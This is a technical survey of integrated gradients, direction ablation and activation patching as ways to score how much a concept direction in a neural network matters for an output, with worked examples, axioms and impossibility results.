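# Integrated gradients, direction ablation and activation patching as measures of concept importance in neural networks

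## Concept directions and what an attribution score claims

A neural network turns an input into an output through many numerical steps. Concept-based interpretability describes those steps in terms a person would recognise, such as stripes in an image, a timestamp on a medical scan or politeness in an email. Networks often represent such a concept as a direction in the space of their internal numbers, and researchers want to know how much a given direction matters for a given output. They use three main methods. Integrated gradients (IG) sums the output's sensitivity along a path from a reference state to the actual one, and so divides the output among the concepts. Direction ablation removes a concept and measures the change in output. Activation patching replaces the concept's value with its value on another input. The three methods can give very different numbers for the same concept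 in the same network because they measure different things.

### Activations and the residual stream

A network consists of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by learned weights, usually applies a simple non-linear function, and passes on the resulting list. The list a layer produces for one input is that layer's activation. An activation of $d$ numbers is a point in $d$-dimensional space, and in a large language model $d$ is often several thousand.

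Most language models are transformers, which keep one such vector for every token (a word or piece of a word). Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector, so that $x_{l+1} = x_l + \text{layer}_l(x_l)$. The running sum is the residual stream, an idea that Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) introduced. Whatever an early layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, so a vector halfway up the network holds contributions from every layer below. *Talking Heads*, a study of how layers in two language models communicate, found that early layers place features in small subspaces of the stream, and later layers read them from there. One such subspace in GPT-2 has three dimensions. These findings are some reason to take directions seriously as units of analysis.

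To study what a direction does, we split the network in two at a layer. The encoder $h$, below the split, turns the input $x$ into an activation $z = h(x)$, and the read-out $g$, above it, turns $z$ into the output, so the whole network computes $g(h(x))$. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka et al., 2026) and *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal et al., 2026) both start from this split. The encoder determines whether a concept is present in $z$, and the read-out determines whether that concept affects the output. The read-out may be a single linear layer if the split is near the output, but it contains most of the network if the split is near the input.

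### Finding the direction

*MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for concept recovery, describes three common ways to find the direction for a concept. The simplest is the difference of class means, which is the average activation over inputs that have the concept minus the average over inputs that lack it. The second is to train a linear probe, a classifier that predicts the concept from the sign of $\langle w, z\rangle + b$, where $z$ is the activation, and use its weight vector $w$ as the direction. The third is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate small network that learns a large dictionary of directions without labels and represents each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. Its encoder computes the coefficients as $\text{ReLU}(Lz + b)$, where ReLU sets negative values to zero, and its decoder computes the sum. A person then names a dictionary entry by looking at the inputs on which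 it is active.

The three vectors can differ, even when the activation has only two numbers. Let the concept contribute $t = +1$ to the first number when present and $t = -1$ when absent, and let some unrelated nuisance add the same random amount $n$ to both numbers. The activation is then $(t + n,\ n)$. The nuisance averages out of the difference of means, which is $(2, 0)$, the direction in which the activation moves when the concept changes. The best classifier subtracts the second number from the first, because this cancels $n$ and leaves $t$ exactly. Its weight vector is $(1, -1)$, which is 45 degrees from the difference of means.

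Fel and colleagues call the direction of movement the pattern and the direction of best detection the filter, a distinction they borrow from neuroimaging. If $v$ is the pattern and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the filter is proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}v$. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives the same formula for the weights of linear discriminant analysis, a standard classifier, but replaces $v$ with the difference of class means. The pattern and filter point in the same direction when the activations vary equally in every direction, which is unlikely in a trained network.

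This gap is serious for attribution, because a score along a probe's weights can be nonzero when the concept has no effect on the output and zero when it does have one. No refinement of the scoring method will fix this. For the read-out $g(z) = z_2$, changing the concept leaves the output unchanged, but the slope along the probe's weights, $(1, -1)$, is not zero. For $g(z) = z_1 + z_2$, switching the concept on changes the output by 2, but the slope along the same weights is zero.

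In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) measured the gap in image classifiers. They pasted timestamps onto photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of hands, and generated cartoon birds with exchangeable parts, so that they could compare each image with a version that lacked the concept. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, the difference of means was closer to the true direction than a classifier's weights were, but the weights better separated images with and without the concept. The comparison favours the difference of means almost by construction, because it defines the true direction as the displacement between images with and without the concept, though an attribution also needs a displacement.

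The difference of means also varies less with the training data than a probe's weight vector does. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained each of its probes five times, holding out a different part of the data each time, and compared the two least similar versions. The median cosine (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) between weight vectors was 0.82 in one language model and 0.84 in another. For the difference of means, it was 0.99.

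None of this corrects for a badly chosen dataset. Horses tend to stand on grass, so the average horse photograph minus the average of the rest points partly towards grass. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) demonstrated the problem with classifier probes on ResNet50, an image network. They trained an ordinary probe for a concept, collected images without the concept that the probe wrongly accepted, and trained a new probe with those images as its positive examples. Although the new probe's training images never included the concept, it still averaged 74% accuracy over 148 concepts, against 81% for the ordinary probes. The two probes' directions had a mean cosine of 0.62. For comparison, the directions for "sink" and "toilet" had a cosine of 0.44. These probes were classifiers, but a difference of means would pick up a correlated property just as readily.

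The usual remedy is matched data. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write pairs of stories for 1,036 concepts. Each pair shares a set-up, with one story for the concept and one for its opposite. The paper treats the direction as defined by both concept and opposite, since honesty versus deception is a different contrast from honesty versus tact. It also reports that classification accuracy converges with far fewer stories than the direction does. With eight stories per side, the difference of means separated unseen stories fairly well (a median AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93, where 0.5 is chance), but directions from two independent samples of eight had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. Directions from two halves of the full set of 1,000 stories per side had a cosine similarity of at least 0.994.

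An SAE contains both kinds of direction. According to Fel and colleagues, each entry's encoder weights act as a filter and its decoder direction as a pattern, so the decoder direction is the one to use for testing what a concept does. That direction may still not match the label it was given, and it may not be stable across training runs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that SAEs trained from different random seeds produce different sets of features.

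### Coefficients, projections and the remainder

Given a list of concept directions $v_1, \dots, v_k$, one can write an activation as

$$z = c_1 v_1 + c_2 v_2 + \dots + c_k v_k + r.$$

The number $c_i$ is the concept coefficient, the amount of direction $i$ present for this input, and $r$ is the remainder that the list leaves out, which can be most of the activation. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) fed two known quantities through a fixed random transformation into an untrained network with random weights. A linear probe recovered both quantities almost perfectly once the network was about 100 units wide, but at a width of 1,024 the quantities linearly explained only about a fifth of the variance in the activations. A successful probe is therefore good evidence that a concept can be read from the layer, but poor evidence that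 the concept makes up much of the activation.

In practice, many people compute the projection $\langle z, v_i\rangle$ instead of $c_i$. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026), for example, scores a new input by projecting its activation onto the concept's direction. For a direction of length 1, the projection equals the coefficient only when the rest of the activation contributes nothing along that direction. Let $v_1 = (1, 0)$ and $v_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, and take an input with $c_1 = 0$ and $c_2 = 5$. The activation is $(3, 4)$, and its projection onto $v_1$ is 3, although the input contains none of the first concept. The coefficient also has a drawback, since it depends on which other directions are on the list. If $v_2$ is removed, the best fit to the same activation gives the first concept a coefficient of 3. Overlap of this kind also makes it hard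 to remove one concept without disturbing another. Scores built on a single direction generally use the projection, and scores built on an SAE use the encoder's amounts, so two scores for the same concept can differ even before the read-out is considered.

### Which output, and over which inputs

An attribution score is also defined for a single output number. For a classifier this is usually a logit, the value the network gives one class before the softmax function converts the values for all classes into probabilities. In a language model each token has a logit, which the last layer computes as the inner product of the final activation with that token's weight vector. The alternative is a margin, the difference between two logits, such as those of "landbird" and "waterbird". A concept that raises both logits by 3 has no effect on the margin, so the margin is the better number to use when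 explaining why the network preferred one class to the other.

Scores can be local, for one input, or dataset-wide. Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) uses both. Pahde and colleagues define the local score as the slope of the read-out along the concept direction, $\langle \nabla g(z), v\rangle$, and the dataset-wide score as the fraction of inputs containing the concept for which this slope is positive. A TCAV score of 1 therefore means that the slope was positive for every such input, however small it was. Averaging local scores can hide effects that cancel out. If a concept adds 3 to the output on half the inputs and subtracts 3 on the rest, its average score is zero. The mean of the squared scores is 9, which reflects the size of the effects but not their sign.

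### Faithfulness and interaction

Researchers call a score faithful when it matches what the network does, but the term means little until they specify what counts as a mismatch. Madsen and colleagues define faithfulness relative to a model, a family of interventions and a tolerance. Their first condition, agreement, requires the change in output predicted from the scores to be within the tolerance of the change observed when the intervention is carried out. Their second, validity, allows only interventions that produce states the model was trained to handle. They use this demanding standard to argue for building interpretable models from scratch. For an ordinary finished network, one can directly test only the agreement condition. In that sense, faithfulness is how well a score predicts the model's behaviour under a stated set of interventions, so the same score can be faithful for one set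 but not another.

Interaction is a common reason for such failures. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021) defines it as any non-additive effect of several features on an outcome. With two concepts there are four combinations to look at, the corner points in *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020). If $f(1,0)$ is the output with the first concept present and the second absent, and so on, the interaction is

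$$f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0).$$

This is the effect of the first concept when the second is present, minus its effect when the second is absent. It is zero exactly when the two effects add.

Whether eight in the morning is "busy" for a bicycle-hire scheme depends on the day. People rent bicycles at eight to get to work on working days, but ride around midday at weekends. In an invented example, the "busy" score on a working day is 10 at eight o'clock and 4 at midday, while at the weekend it is 1 at eight o'clock and 9 at midday. Moving from midday to eight o'clock adds 6 on a working day and subtracts 8 at the weekend. The interaction is the difference between these two effects, $(10 - 4) - (1 - 9) = 14$. A score of 6 for "eight o'clock" is therefore faithful on working days but wrong at weekends by 14, the size of the interaction.

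The pattern comes from real rental data in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018), where a sum of single-feature terms imitated a neural network's predictions with a typical error of 0.98. Adding terms for pairs of features reduced the error to 0.60. A label is interaction-heavy when, as here, no sum of single-concept terms approximates it well. Interaction also depends on the scale of the output. If two concepts each add 2 to a logit that starts at zero, they have no interaction on the logit scale. On the two-class probability scale, the values are 0.50 with neither concept, 0.88 with either one alone and 0.98 with both, which gives an interaction of −0.28.

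### Three questions about one direction

People can mean at least three things when they ask whether a concept matters. They may want to divide the output among the concepts so that the shares add up to a total, which integrated gradients does. They may want to know whether the model needs the concept, which direction ablation tests by removing it. Or they may want to know what would change if the concept had the value it has on another input, which activation patching tests.

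When the read-out is affine (a weighted sum plus a constant), $g(z) = \langle w, z\rangle + b$, the distinction hardly matters. If $a$ is the projection of $z$ onto a unit direction $v$, IG and ablation both give $a\langle w, v\rangle$ when the baseline (the value that stands for the concept's absence) is zero. Patching in the value $a'$ from another input changes the output by $(a' - a)\langle w, v\rangle$. Fel and colleagues prove that penalties built on these scores all vanish under the same condition, $\langle w, v\rangle = 0$, provided the inputs vary along $v$. Kůr and colleagues reach a similar result for three related rules: adding a concept to an empty baseline, removing it from the full activation, and multiplying its amount by the gradient. On a ResNet-50 cut before its final affine layer, the contributions added up exactly, apart from rounding.

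For most cuts, the read-out $g$ is not affine, so its slope along $v$ changes from point to point. The methods sample $g$ at different points. IG samples the slope all along a path from the baseline, ablation compares $g$ at two endpoints, and patching evaluates $g$ at the value the other input supplies.

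## Integrated gradients as a way to divide the output among concepts

Integrated gradients corrects a fault in an older score, the slope $\langle \nabla g(z), v\rangle$ that TCAV uses. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced TCAV in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), using a linear probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1, as the direction $v$. Because even a random set of images yields such a vector, they retrained the probe many times, typically 500, and kept only concepts whose share of positive slopes consistently differed from 0.5.

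### Where the slope fails

The slope gives the effect of a very small change at the actual activation, which can be far from the effect of having the concept at all. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, gave a one-variable example, which we can read as a read-out that depends on a single concept coefficient $c$:

$$g(c) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - c).$$

The output rises from 0 to 1 as $c$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1, a flattening called saturation. At $c = 2$ the slope is zero, so a slope-based score for the concept is also zero, even though the output would be 0 without the concept.

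Saturation is common in real networks. In the earlier paper *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) gradually brightened thirty random photographs from black and recorded an image classifier's output. The output flattened for every photograph, and for most of them at about a fifth of full brightness. The logits flattened too, so the softmax function was not the cause. In a photograph of a reflex camera, the pixels with the largest gradients lay mostly beside and above the camera. Blanking out those regions raised the network's score for "reflex camera" from 0.994 to 0.997.

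The slope can also make an irrelevant concept look important. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, trained a small network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones in images where the bars were red or green at random. Colour could not help with the task, and the network reached 100% test accuracy. TCAV still rated colour significant in two of the network's three layers, whereas an IG-based score did not. However, TCAV counts only the sign of the slope, while Schrouff and colleagues averaged the IG scores, including their size. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the averaging and not from the path.

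### The formula and its proof

IG replaces the slope at one point with the average slope along a path. Sundararajan and colleagues defined it for pixels and other input features, but the same construction works for concept coefficients. Write the actual activation as $z = \sum_i c_i v_i + r$ and the baseline activation as $z' = \sum_i c_i' v_i + r'$, and join them by a straight line:

$$z(\alpha) = z' + \alpha (z - z'), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

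As $\alpha$ increases by a small amount $d\alpha$, concept $i$ moves the activation by $(c_i - c_i')\,v_i\, d\alpha$. To first order, that part of the movement changes the output by $(c_i - c_i')\,\langle \nabla g(z(\alpha)), v_i\rangle\, d\alpha$. Adding up these changes over the whole path gives the score

$$\text{IG}_i = (c_i - c_i') \int_0^1 \langle \nabla g(z(\alpha)), v_i \rangle \, d\alpha.$$

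A concept's score is its change from the baseline multiplied by the average slope along its direction. In the saturated example, $c$ moves from 0 to 2, and the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average slope is one half, so the score is $2 \times \tfrac12 = 1$, which is the entire output.

The remainder gets a score in the same way, $\text{IG}_r = \int_0^1 \langle \nabla g(z(\alpha)), r - r' \rangle \, d\alpha$. Completeness, the property that the scores add up to the difference between the output and the output at the baseline, then takes two lines to prove. Because $z - z'$ is the sum of all the concept changes and $r - r'$, and because the inner product is additive,

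$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i + \text{IG}_r = \int_0^1 \langle \nabla g(z(\alpha)), z - z' \rangle \, d\alpha = \int_0^1 \frac{d}{d\alpha}\, g(z(\alpha)) \, d\alpha = g(z) - g(z').$$

The middle step is the chain rule, and the last is the fundamental theorem of calculus. The proof needs $g$ to be differentiable almost everywhere along the path, which is not always the case. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives the example of $\max(x_1, x_2)$ on the path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. The two inputs are equal at every point on this path, so neither partial derivative exists there. Software will still return a number for each input, but the split depends on how the software breaks ties.

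The proof doesn't require the directions to be meaningful, so the scores for ten random vectors plus a remainder also add up exactly. Completeness is therefore a check on the arithmetic, but it is not evidence that the chosen directions are the right concepts.

### Computing the scores

In practice, one replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ points on the path. One computes the gradient of $g$ at each point, averages the $m$ gradient vectors, takes the inner product of the average with each $v_i$, and multiplies by $c_i - c_i'$. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026), a method for concept explanations of vision models, uses 50 to 300. Finally, one compares the total of the scores with $g(z) - g(z')$ and adds points if they don't match.

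The score also depends on where in each interval the gradient is sampled. Sundararajan and colleagues sample the far end. In the saturated example with 20 intervals, this puts only nine points on the rising part, because the tenth lands on the kink, where software usually takes the slope to be zero. The resulting score is 0.90, and with 300 intervals it is 0.993. Sampling the middle of each interval gives exactly 1 with only 20 intervals.

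The check can also fail because of a problem that more points will not solve. Transformers contain normalisation layers, which divide an activation by its size. A two-number version is $g(z) = z_1 / \lVert z \rVert$, with the output at zero set to 0. At $z = (3, 4)$ the output is 0.6, and it is 0.6 at every point after zero on the line from zero to $z$, so the entire change happens at the start of the path. At position $\alpha$, the first coordinate contributes $0.384/\alpha$ to its integral and the second contributes $-0.384/\alpha$. Fifty intervals, sampled at their far ends, give scores of $1.73$ and $-1.73$, while three hundred give $2.41$ and $-2.41$. The scores keep growing as intervals are added, but their total stays at zero instead of 0.6. Real normalisation layers add a small constant to the divisor, which eventually stops the growth but makes the scores depend on that constant.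 The ranking of concepts alone would not reveal this problem. Starting the path from a baseline other than the zero vector avoids it.

The check covers only the total. Errors of opposite sign in two concepts' scores cancel in the sum, so it is worth confirming that the individual scores also stop changing when $m$ doubles.

### What the list must contain

The scores sum to the full change in output only if they cover everything that changes between baseline and input. In a language model, the sum must run over token positions as well as concepts, because attention layers above the cut let activations at earlier tokens affect the output at the last token. If an analyst changes only the last token's activation and holds the others fixed, the scores sum to the effect of that one activation, a different and often smaller total.

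All the directions must also come from the same layer. Whatever layer 5 adds to the residual stream is normally still present at layer 6, so summing scores from both layers counts the same contribution twice.

*Contrastive Concept Importance* (Visser, Roberts and Hammer, 2026) applies IG to concept coefficients, with zero as the baseline, to explain why an image classifier prefers one class to another. It approximates each activation as a non-negative combination of ten directions extracted from images of the target class, and attributes the margin between the two logits to these concepts. The sign of a score shows which class the concept favours. For example, one concept extracted from beagle images has a strongly negative score for beagle against English foxhound, so it favours the foxhound. But the gradients come from the reconstructed activation, so the scores divide the reconstructed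 margin and not the real one. If the real margin were 5 and the reconstructed margin 3.5, no concept would account for the missing 1.5. Visser and colleagues therefore advise caution about the size of the scores, but they report that the ranking and signs hold up when they intervene on the original activation.

To keep the real output, one can either give the remainder its own score, as in the proof above, or leave the remainder in place at both ends of the path. In the second case $r' = r$, the remainder scores zero, and the concepts divide $g(z) - g(r)$, the change in output from removing all of them together. The totals divided in the two cases can be very different if the SAE leaves much of the activation unexplained.

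Scoring one concept at a time loses completeness in a less obvious way. Schrouff and colleagues take the projection of $z - z'$ onto a single concept direction and multiply it by the average slope along that direction. They note that such scores are not complete. Their own formula for a two-class model cut before its last layer shows why. With a baseline at which the model is undecided, the score of a unit direction $v$ is

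$$\left(\frac{\langle v, w\rangle}{\lVert w \rVert}\right)^2 \big(p - 0.5\big),$$

where $w$ is the weight vector of the last layer and $p$ is the predicted probability. Suppose $p = 0.9$ and two concept directions each lie 30 degrees from $w$. The squared cosine is 0.75, so each concept scores 0.3, and together they account for 0.6 of a change that is only 0.4. For perpendicular directions that span the space, the squared cosines add up to 1 and the problem disappears. For overlapping ones, the scores need coefficients fitted jointly, since each projection includes some of the other concept.

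### Cost compared with ablation

Schrouff and colleagues also try a baseline that differs from the input only in the concept itself, $z' = z - \lambda v$. The whole path then runs along $v$, so the score reduces to $g(z) - g(z')$. For a single concept, IG with this baseline therefore gives the same score as an ablation, but more slowly, because it computes dozens of gradients where the ablation needs only one extra run of the read-out.

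IG takes less compute than ablation when there are many concepts. Each gradient computation covers every concept, so IG needs $m$ of them however many concepts there are, whereas ablation needs one run per concept. A gradient computation takes roughly as much compute as three ordinary runs, so IG with 50 points takes about as much as 150 ablations. For ten concepts, ablation takes far less compute. But with an SAE on a 200-token prompt, 50 dictionary entries might be active at each token, and ablating each one separately would take 10,000 runs, while IG would still take 50 gradient computations. Both methods can reuse the activations below the cut and run only the read-out.

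When there are many outputs, ablation can take less computation than IG. Suppose we want to know how each of 1,000 features in one layer influences each of 1,000 features in the next. Every target feature needs its own gradients, so IG with 50 points takes 50,000 gradient computations. Ablation takes only 1,000 runs, because removing one source feature shows its effect on all the target features at once. But to measure how much each separate connection matters for the network's final output, ablating connections one by one takes a million runs. A gradient-based estimate that uses the slope at a single point takes less computation, and is described below under activation patching.

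### The axioms and the argument from coordinates

IG handles saturation, and its attributions add up to the change in output. Sundararajan and colleagues wanted to make the stronger claim that a few reasonable requirements rule out almost every other method. They found every empirical test they could think of unsatisfactory, because a bad result might come from the perturbed data, the model or the attribution method.

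The first requirement is sensitivity, which means that if the input differs from the baseline in only one feature and the output differs too, that feature must get a non-zero score. The plain slope fails this requirement, as the saturated example shows. A feature that the function ignores must get a score of zero. Scores must depend only on the function a network computes, not on how the network implements it. If a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores must be the same weighted sum of theirs. Because of this linearity, the score for a margin is the score for one logit minus the score for the other. Completeness is also required. Features that play interchangeable roles and have equal values must get equal scores.

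One of these requirements, implementation invariance, is weaker for concepts than for pixels. Two networks that compute the same function from images to labels must give identical pixel scores, but their hidden layers may differ, so their concept scores may differ too. IG at a hidden layer is invariant only to how the later layers compute the output from that layer.

IG is not the only method that meets all of these requirements. Any route from baseline to input gives a path method, with its own complete set of scores. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, switches features from baseline to actual value one at a time and averages over every order. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that it meets the same requirements, and object to it mainly because it takes a lot of computation and runs the network on odd mixtures of input and baseline.

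Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, give another reason to prefer the straight-line path. A hidden layer's activation is a vector, and the choice of axes for describing it is often arbitrary. If we rotate the axes so that one points from the baseline to the actual activation, all the other coordinates are equal at both ends, so they should get zero attribution. The researchers argue that IG is the only method that meets this requirement as well as the four standard ones: implementation invariance, linearity, completeness and zero attribution for ignored features.

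Other paths can give a nonzero score to a concept that is absent at both ends. Let $g(z) = z_1^2 z_2$, with a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an activation of $(1,1)$, and take the path that raises $z_1$ first and then $z_2$. The coefficient of the direction $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$ is zero at both ends of this path, but it rises to $1/\sqrt2$ at the corner before falling back, and integrating the slope along this direction gives a score of $-1/6$. The other diagonal direction, $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, gets $7/6$, so the scores still add up to the correct total of 1. On the straight path, the coefficient of $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ stays at zero throughout, so its score is zero.

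The Apollo argument starts from a theorem by the economist Eric Friedman that methods meeting the four standard requirements are path methods or averages of them. Sundararajan and colleagues used the same theorem. Friedman was dividing the cost of a project among participants, and *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) shows that he assumed costs never fall when demand rises and nobody's share is negative. Neither assumption holds for neural networks, where features push the output both up and down. The paper also gives the counterexample of a path that doubles back on itself. Such a path meets all four requirements but can give a feature a negative score even when the function never decreases, which no average of forward-moving paths can do. The uniqueness claim is therefore false as Sundararajan and colleagues stated it, and the Apollo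 argument has the same gap. Lundstrom and colleagues repair the theorem by also requiring that no feature score below zero if the function never decreases on the way from baseline to input, which makes the argument's first step valid.

The argument's second premise is that the path through activation space should not depend on the list of directions. Without it, the coordinate requirement doesn't exclude the corner path, because we could recompute Shapley values after turning the axes. A coordinate that is the same at both ends would make no difference when switched, so it would score zero and Shapley values would meet the requirement. The premise seems right for the residual stream if we don't know which directions are meaningful. It is less compelling for someone who already has a list of concepts and regards them as the true units, since it is then natural to switch those concepts one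 at a time. The argument also leaves the choice of baseline open.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn derive IG from other sets of requirements. For example, among methods whose paths only move forward, IG is the only one that treats interchangeable features equally and gives the same scores when a feature is measured in different units. These results make IG a principled choice, but anyone who rejects one of the requirements can reasonably pick another method. The choice can change the scores. If two coefficients are 1 and 3 and the read-out equals the smaller one, IG gives all the credit to the smaller coefficient, while Shapley splits it evenly.

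### Activations that no input produces

The points between $z'$ and $z$ are mixtures of the two that may not correspond to any input. Training did not constrain the network's behaviour at these points, yet the scores depend on it. Saturation makes this worse. If the output flattens a fifth of the way along the path, nearly all of the credit comes from that first fifth, where the activation least resembles the real one.

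The path affects only how integrated gradients divides the total among concepts, not the total itself. If the baseline is the activation of another real input, that total is the difference between two outputs the model really gives. Using only natural activations would also lose information. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that no statistic of natural activations and outputs can in general determine the effect of editing an activation in a direction the data never explored. Adding a linear term to the read-out that is zero on all the observed activations leaves every observation unchanged, but can give the response along the new direction any value. The gradient of the actual network does contain information about this response.

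Their experiments support the theory. On the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the language model Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Removing the SAE feature that a correlation-style method ranked first hardly changes that probability, while removing the one it ranked 23rd raises it to 0.403. A single gradient computation predicted both results closely. Across four combinations of model and SAE, gradients correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of single-feature ablations that had any effect, compared with 17–35% for a linear probe.

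This is good evidence that gradients predict the effects of edits. It is weaker support for IG, because Guo and colleagues measured the gradient at the real activation, not at points along a path. It is still unclear whether the slopes halfway to a zero vector reflect anything the model does on real inputs, and the answer probably varies with the layer and the baseline.

### The impossibility theorems

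A more basic objection is to completeness itself. Requiring the scores to add up to the change in output from a distant baseline makes each score depend on the model's behavior far from the input, which may be irrelevant to what the user wants to know. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) formalized this objection in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*.

Suppose there is one concept, with value $c = 2$ and a baseline of 0, and three possible read-outs. The first is the saturated function from before, which is flat around $c = 2$. The second is $c/3$ up to $c = 1.5$ and $c - 1$ afterwards, so it rises at 2. The third is $c$ up to $c = 1.5$ and $3 - c$ afterwards, so it falls at 2. All three go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Completeness therefore forces a score of 1 in every case, although a small increase in the concept would leave the first output unchanged, raise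 the second and lower the third.

The theorems cover any method that is complete and linear, including IG and SHAP, which is based on Shapley values. Linear has a narrower meaning here than in the axioms above. It means that if the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature must get the score that its own function would give it. The user has to decide, using only the scores, which of two candidate behaviours the output shows as one feature varies within a distance $\delta$ of its actual value.

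The result depends on two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously over an interval somewhat wider than the range in question, and the baseline must put some weight on the part of that interval outside the range. Second, for each candidate behaviour, the class of possible models must contain every model that behaves that way within the range and continues outside it as a continuous function made of two linear pieces. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption when the candidate behaviours are themselves piecewise linear.

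Under these assumptions, for any local behaviour and any score one cares to name, some model in the class has both. It follows that every decision rule based on the scores satisfies

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1.$$

Sensitivity is the probability of detecting the behaviour when the model has it, and specificity is the probability of not reporting it when the model lacks it. Each is measured on the model in the class for which it is lowest. A coin toss also has a sensitivity and specificity that add up to 1. The plain gradient can reach the maximum total of 2 when the question is whether the output responds to sufficiently small changes.

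This is a worst-case result, so it may not describe trained networks. It shows that IG scores carry no guarantee about local behaviour unless the user knows more about the model, not that they are usually misleading. If the read-out is affine, for instance, the class is not rich and the sign of the slope follows from the score. But the failure also occurs with simple functions. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for functions of the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, the score of any complete and linear method at $x = 1$ has the wrong sign with a probability between 25% and 50% for a range of baselines.

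They also tested trained networks on eight standard datasets, with ten networks per dataset. One task was to decide whether raising or lowering a feature by up to 10% of its range would increase the output. Another was to detect whether the output varied more strongly with the feature than it did in 80% of comparison cases. IG and SHAP were close to chance at both. Simpler local methods such as the gradient could do better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images. The features were network inputs, which for images meant single pixels, and this is a hard test because one pixel rarely matters much. The experiments do not show how well IG would do with concept directions, though nothing in the theorems rules out applying them to concept coefficients.

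An IG score is thus a concept's share of the change in output from the baseline to the input, and it should not be used to predict what happens if the concept becomes slightly stronger or weaker. To predict that, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly with different values of the feature. For a concept, this means setting its coefficient to each value of interest and rerunning the read-out, which is easy with access to the network's weights.

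## Direction ablation as a test of what the model needs

Direction ablation sets a concept to its baseline and compares the model's output before and after. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the usual operation subtracts the activation's projection onto that direction:

$$\tilde z = z - \langle z, v\rangle\, v.$$

Direction ablation removes an activation's component along a unit vector $v$, giving $\tilde z = z - (z \cdot v)v$. The score is the resulting drop in output, $g(z) - g(\tilde z)$. If $z = (3, 4)$ and $v = (1, 0)$, the ablated activation is $(0, 4)$. The component perpendicular to $v$ is unchanged, and repeating the ablation has no further effect. If $v$ were twice as long, the formula would subtract four times the projection and leave the concept at minus three times its original value. The formula also sets the component along $v$ to zero, though some researchers prefer to set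 it to its dataset mean.

### Which layers and which tokens

The formula doesn't specify which layers or tokens to ablate. Ablating at one layer tests whether the layers above it need the direction at that point. Ablating at every layer tests whether the model can produce its output without using the direction at all. If we ablate only at the last token, the concept remains at earlier tokens, and later attention layers can copy it back to the last token.

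The residual stream makes this recovery easy. After an ablation at layer $l$, the next activation is $x_{l+1} = \tilde x_l + \text{layer}_l(\tilde x_l)$, and its projection onto $v$ is

$$\langle x_{l+1}, v\rangle = 0 + \langle \text{layer}_l(\tilde x_l), v\rangle.$$

Ablating a direction at one layer removes what earlier layers wrote along it, but later layers can write the concept again. Suppose a text is about medicine, and the "medicine" direction has a projection of 2 at the last token in layer 10. Later layers add another 1.5 by reading words such as "nurse" at earlier tokens, so the final value is normally 3.5. Ablating the direction at the last token in layer 10 leaves 1.5. If any final value above 1 produces the same output, the ablation score is zero, although the model relies on the topic with or without the ablation.

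Ablating everywhere prevents this, but assumes that the concept keeps the same direction from layer to layer. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, tracked concept directions through 29 language models. The directions at the start and end of a run of layers where a concept takes shape had a mean cosine of only 0.285, ignoring sign. By comparison, two estimates of the direction at a single layer, made from separate halves of the data, typically had a cosine of about 0.97. Some of the difference is noise, since directions are harder to estimate where a concept has barely formed, but noise is unlikely to explain all of it. A direction taken from layer 20 may therefore miss the concept at layer 10 and remove something else.

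### The case for ablation

The best argument for ablation is that it assumes little. It runs the network with and without one direction, and the score is the difference between the two outputs. It doesn't require choosing a path of intermediate activations, and it doesn't use gradients, which can vanish when the output saturates. The output therefore doesn't have to be differentiable, so it can be the word a model prints or whether the code it writes passes a test. Ablation also tests necessity directly. If the answer stays the same when a direction is removed at one place in the network, the model did not need that direction there for that answer.

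Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) applied direction ablation to truth in *From Directions to Cones*. They gave five language models short statements such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and asked for "Yes" or "No". The models nearly always answered correctly. The researchers then removed a single direction at every layer and every token. In four models, this turned "Yes" into "No" for every true statement the model had answered correctly, and in the fifth it did so for 98.6% of such statements.

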